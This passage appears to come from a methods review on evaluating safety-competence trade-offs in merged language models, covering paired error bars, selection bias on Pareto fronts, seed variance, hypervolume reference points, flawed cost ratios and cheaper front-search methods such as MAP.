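| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | ±11 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | ±4 points |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point | ±2 points |

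Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts.

The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score. The model merged with LED-Merging gave harmful answers to 84 of the 400 HarmBench requests, and the model merged with task arithmetic did so for 106, a difference of 5.5 points. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be ±5.9 points, so the interval would include zero.

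But both models answered the same requests, and some requests are harder to refuse than others. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends taking the difference on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences:

SE_paired = √(Var(d)/n)

where d is 1 if only the first model gave a harmful answer, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 70 requests drew harmful answers from both models. Then 36 drew one only from task arithmetic and 14 only from LED-Merging. The interval shrinks to ±3.4 points, and the difference is now clearly above zero. Readers can't do this calculation from two published averages, so researchers should publish the paired intervals or the result for each prompt.

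Pairing also reduces the number of prompts a study needs. An unpaired comparison needs about 1,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points around an ASR of 20%. A paired comparison needs just under 400 if the models agree as often as in this example.

These formulas assume independent prompts, but the prompts in safety tests are often related. Suppose a test contains 50 harmful requests, each reworded in eight ways. If a model treats all eight versions of a request alike, the 400 prompts provide only as much information as 50, and the interval is ±11 points instead of ±4. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that adds the covariance within each group of related questions. The bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data, also works if it resamples whole requests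 with all their rewordings. Repeated answers to the same prompt need to be grouped in the same way.

Such mistakes appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. An interval published as ±4 points should then be between ±7 and ±10. A simple check is to run the whole evaluation twice on one model. If the two runs differ significantly more often than chance would predict, the intervals are too narrow.

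Comparing many schemes makes false positives more likely. Five schemes make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, tests every pair and corrects for the number of tests. One of its options is Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

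### Why the best merge looks better than it is

Suppose a researcher tries 20 merges that all have a true ASR of 20%. With 400 prompts and independent measurement errors, the lowest measured ASR will average about 16%, or about 15% if the researcher tries 100 merges. With 20 merges and only 50 prompts, it will average about 10%. A researcher who picks the merge with the lowest measured ASR will therefore underestimate its true ASR, and the merge will be no safer than the others. The bias is smaller if the merges share most of their errors, as they may when they answer the same prompts. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all of them, the bias halves.

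A merged model can reach the Pareto front because chance raised its measured score for either safety or competence. The measured front therefore tends to look better than the true one, especially for a merging method with more settings tried. Trying more settings on the same prompts can't correct this, so researchers need to choose settings on one set of prompts and report scores from another.

*Mind the Gap* (2022) describes a subtler error that can remain after the split. Suppose three merges form the front on the first set of prompts and are then all scored on the second.

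| Merge | Safety and competence, first set | Safety and competence, second set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 60 | 78, 61 |
| B | 75, 65 | 74, 59 |
| C | 70, 70 | 71, 68 |

On the second set, A dominates B. A researcher who drops B and publishes a front of A and C has used the second set to choose models, although a developer relying on the first set might well have picked B. *Mind the Gap* proposes drawing two fronts through the chosen settings, an optimistic one through the best results on new data (A and C) and a pessimistic one through the worst (B and C). The gap between them shows how reliably the first set identified good settings.

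Computing hypervolume introduces this error automatically, because a dominated point adds nothing to the area. Agarwal and colleagues computed their hypervolumes on held-out questions, which avoids most of the selection bias, but the values still correspond to the optimistic front.

### Repeat the training

The models a merging scheme produces vary with the random seeds used to train the parents, so an interval calculated from prompts on one set of weights understates the uncertainty in a claim about the scheme. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap in compliance between two seeds, which is larger than the ±4 points from sampling 400 prompts.

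If scores from repeated training runs have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for their mean is about ±2.5s with three runs, ±1.2s with five and ±0.7s with ten. When s is 3 points, three runs give an interval of about ±7.5 points. Cai and colleagues trained every model with three seeds but published only the averages, so readers can't tell which of the smaller differences would appear again if the training were repeated.

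Repeating the search is not a substitute for retraining the parents. Agarwal and colleagues ran each search ten times with the same parents, so their averages show how reliably a search finds good merges of those parents, but not whether TIES would still come first if someone trained the parents again. When the parents are public models that nobody can retrain, the nearest alternative is to test several pairs of parents.

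When combining fronts from several runs, averaging the points can mislead. If one run's best model scores 90 on safety and 50 on competence, and another's scores 50 and 90, their average is 70 on both, which neither run achieved. A better summary plots, for each level of competence, the highest safety score that at least half of the runs reached. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) provides software for showing how fronts vary between runs.

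### Hypervolume and the reference point

When one front lies entirely above another, its hypervolume is at least as large for any reference point. When the fronts cross, which one has the larger hypervolume can depend on the reference point. The table gives the hypervolumes of the three merges in Ma, Liu and colleagues' comparison.

| Reference point (safety, competence) | Model Stock | Task arithmetic | LED-Merging |
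|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3,819 | **4,012** | 3,941 |
| (70, 40) | 0 | 51 | **89** |
| (50, 49) | **149** | 131 | 26 |

Each scheme has the largest hypervolume from one of the reference points. From (70, 40), Model Stock's hypervolume is zero because its safety is below 70. From (50, 49), LED-Merging's rectangle is less than one point high. Task arithmetic's lead over LED-Merging from (0, 0) is uncertain, because sampling error alone gives task arithmetic's hypervolume a standard error of about 160, more than twice the lead.

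A plain average of the two scores has the same weakness. It ranks LED-Merging first, at 64.4 against 64.0 for task arithmetic, because a point of safety counts as much as a point of accuracy. Task arithmetic ranks first only if safety counts for between 35% and 46% of the average.

The choice of reference point can also reverse the ranking of larger sets of results. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) compares two sets for which lower scores are better. Set A contains the extremes (0, 5) and (5, 0), and set B contains (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point at (11, 11), A has a hypervolume of 96 and B has 94. At (6, 6), A has 11 and B has 19. Moving the reference point farther away favors the extremes over the compromises between them. Even a small move can reverse the ranking. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017),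 one set leads another by 44 to 40 with the reference point at (11, 9) but trails by 48 to 49 with it at (10, 11).

A common reference point is zero on every score. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses it because accuracy can't be lower. But if every merge is already fairly safe, differences in safety barely change the hypervolume measured from zero. Halving the ASR from 4% to 2% raises the hypervolume of a single merge by about 2%, the same as raising its accuracy from 60% to 61.25%.

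Another choice is a point slightly worse than the lowest value of each score on the front. If the best methods define that front, weaker methods can fall outside the measured region and all score zero, as *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns. That study instead sets the point from the results of random sampling, so no competing method determines it.

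For merges, a natural reference point is the lower of the two parents' scores on each test. If each parent is better at its own speciality, both have a hypervolume of zero relative to this point, so any positive hypervolume comes from merging. In Ma, Liu and colleagues' comparison, the point is (58, 79), and all three merges have a hypervolume of zero. Researchers should choose the reference point before they see the results and check whether another reasonable choice changes the ranking.

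### Compare competence at the same level of safety

Comparing two curves at the same level of one loss requires no reference point. In the two-weight example, at a safety loss of 0.14, the weighted average's domain loss is 2.28 higher than the full front's, and this difference measures the competence lost unnecessarily by averaging.

A developer can set a limit on the ASR and look for the most competent merge within it. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) treats the choice of settings this way, minimizing one risk while keeping another below a limit. Among the three merges, task arithmetic is the most competent within a 30% limit, but only LED-Merging meets a 25% limit. The limit reflects a preference, as a reference point does, but developers can relate it directly to their own requirements.

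The measured ASR should be far enough below the limit to allow for noise. With 400 independent prompts, a developer can accept at most 85 harmful answers and still have less than a 5% risk of approving a model whose true ASR is 25% or higher. LED-Merging gave 84, so it passes. This maximum is valid for a single merge chosen in advance. If the developer tests 20 merges and divides the 5% risk equally among them, the maximum falls to about 75 and LED-Merging fails. Errors by the judge would require a further correction.

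A study should give results at several limits, because a single limit shows only one part of the front. If a scheme has no merge close to a limit, its apparent disadvantage there may be due only to a gap in the sweep.

### Problems with cost ratios

Cai and colleagues summarise each trade-off as the competence lost per point of safety gained:

cost ratio = max(0, competence lost / (safety gained + ε))

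where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower ratio is supposed to mean a better trade-off.

The ratio becomes unstable when the gain in safety is small. Suppose a model loses one point of competence. If safety rises by 10 points, the ratio is 0.1. If safety rises by 0.25 points, which is one request in 400, the ratio is 4. If safety falls by 0.25 points, the ratio is −4, which the formula replaces with zero. Changing two answers out of 400 therefore moves the model from a very poor score to a perfect one, even though it is now worse than the original on both safety and competence.

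Cai and colleagues' results for Qwen show a milder version of the problem. When they grouped attention heads by gradient conflict alone, training the second group lowered competence by 22.1 points and raised safety by 23.4, a loss of 0.95 points of competence per point of safety gained. Training the third group lowered competence by 24.2 points and raised safety by 15.0, a ratio of 1.61. The ratio was 70% higher for the third group mostly because the gain in safety was smaller, as the loss of competence was only a tenth larger.

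Replacing negative values with zero also hides improvements. Cai and colleagues calculate a second ratio from MMLU accuracy alone. For Mistral, training one group of heads raised MMLU accuracy by 0.64 points and training another raised it by 2.89 points, with almost the same gain in safety, but both ratios appear as 0.00.

These problems affect the evidence that conflict scores predict how much domain competence safety training removes. Cai and colleagues report correlations between 0.73 and 0.95 across the three models, but each correlation uses only four ratios of competence lost to safety gained, one for each group of heads. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Publishing the two changes in each ratio separately, each with its interval, would avoid all these problems.

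### Finding the front with fewer evaluations

A full sweep can be expensive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, give the example of four updates with five possible coefficients each, which makes 625 merges. Testing each merge on four tasks at a minute per test would take almost 42 hours. Their method tests a small sample of merges and predicts the scores of the rest. For a safety update and a domain update, it works as follows:

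1. Choose a sample of coefficient pairs (λ_1, λ_2), build the merged models and measure both scores for each.
2. For each score, fit a quadratic function of the coefficients:

   score ≈ e + b_1λ_1 + b_2λ_2 + ½a_11λ_1² + a_12λ_1λ_2 + ½a_22λ_2²

3. Search the two fitted functions for coefficient pairs that no other pair dominates. Li and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-III, but a fine grid is enough for two coefficients.
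4. Build some of the merges on the predicted front and measure their real scores.

The method fits each score by ordinary linear regression on the coefficients, their squares and their pairwise products, and needs no gradients from the network. The regression estimates six numbers per score for two updates and 45 for eight. A quadratic can predict an accuracy above 100%, so for scores with fixed limits the method passes the quadratic's output through an S-shaped function that keeps it within those limits. Evaluating a fitted function takes about four millionths of a second, so the third step takes almost no time.

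Like the earlier theory of quadratic losses, the method is most reliable when the updates are small. In the two-weight example the approximation is exact. If λ_1 is the safety update's coefficient, the safety loss is

S = 5 − 10λ_1 + 5λ_1² + ½λ_2²

so six well-chosen merges would determine it completely. The coefficient a_12 is zero here. In general it estimates the interaction between the two updates.

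Fitting a function also reduces random error, because it pools the results of all the merges. With 30 merges, six fitted parameters and independent errors, the standard error of a predicted score is typically about 45% of that of a single measurement. Choosing from the fitted curve therefore depends less on luck than choosing the best raw score. Fitting does not remove errors that all the merges share.

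On pairs of image-classification tasks, Li and colleagues compared MAP's front, built from 30 sampled merges, with the front from a direct search of 200. The quadratic explained about 95% of the variance in the scores, and models from MAP's front won 49.8% of comparisons with models from the direct search. This win rate is weak evidence that the fronts match, because it compares one score at a time. A front containing only models that score (100, 0) and (0, 100) would win exactly half of its comparisons with a single model, whether that model scored (60, 60) or (40, 40). Distances between the fronts are more informative. For two chest X-ray tasks, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1, the average distance between MAP's front and one built from 400 merges was about 0.015.

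The approximation gets worse as the number of updates grows. With eight updates and 250 merges, it explained 87% of the variance. It could also fail for two updates if the scores change abruptly. The scores of some merged language models collapse at particular settings, and a smooth curve fitted across such a drop would be wrong on both sides. Li and colleagues tested merges of language models for mathematics, code and different languages, but did not score any of them for safety. A developer should therefore leave several merges out of the fit and compare their predicted scores with their measured ones.

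In some of the language merges, the front contained only one or a few models. Li and colleagues call this a limitation, since MAP cannot detect in advance whether two tasks trade off. In a study of safety and competence, such a small front would be a useful result, because it would show that the two goals hardly conflict within that merging scheme at those settings.

Li and colleagues also combine MAP with Bayesian search. This version starts with six merges and adds three at a time where the quadratic fits worst or its error is most uncertain. With 9 or 12 merges in total, it usually found a better front than the same number of merges chosen at random, but the advantage shrank as the number grew. Agarwal and colleagues' MOBO-Merge needs over 100 merges, but it does not assume a quadratic, so it is more suitable for schemes such as TIES, where changing the trimming level can have irregular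 effects.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of merges, combines and alters the settings of the best ones, and repeats this over many generations. It makes few assumptions but needs many evaluations. For two tasks, Li and colleagues count 2,500 evaluations for an evolutionary method called MOEA/D and 60 for MAP. *MERGE³* (2025) tests each merge on a small subset of questions and estimates the full score with item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers a candidate's ability from the questions they answer correctly. Crisostomi, who presents the method in his thesis, reports that it reduces the computation needed for evaluation by a factor of up to 50.

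These shortcuts are ways to choose merges, but the published scores should still come from real merged models, tested in full on prompts that the search did not use.

### What to publish with a trade-off curve

- The scores of both parents and the base model on every test.
- All the merges tried, with their settings and scores, including those that are not on the front.
- The range of settings searched and the number of merges tried for each scheme.
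- The prompts used to choose settings and the separate prompts used for the final scores.
- The number of training runs and the variation between them.
- A paired interval for each important difference, with the number of independent prompts behind it.
- The competence of each scheme at several limits on the ASR, and the reference point for any hypervolume.
- Over-refusal and the share of unusable replies, next to the ASR.
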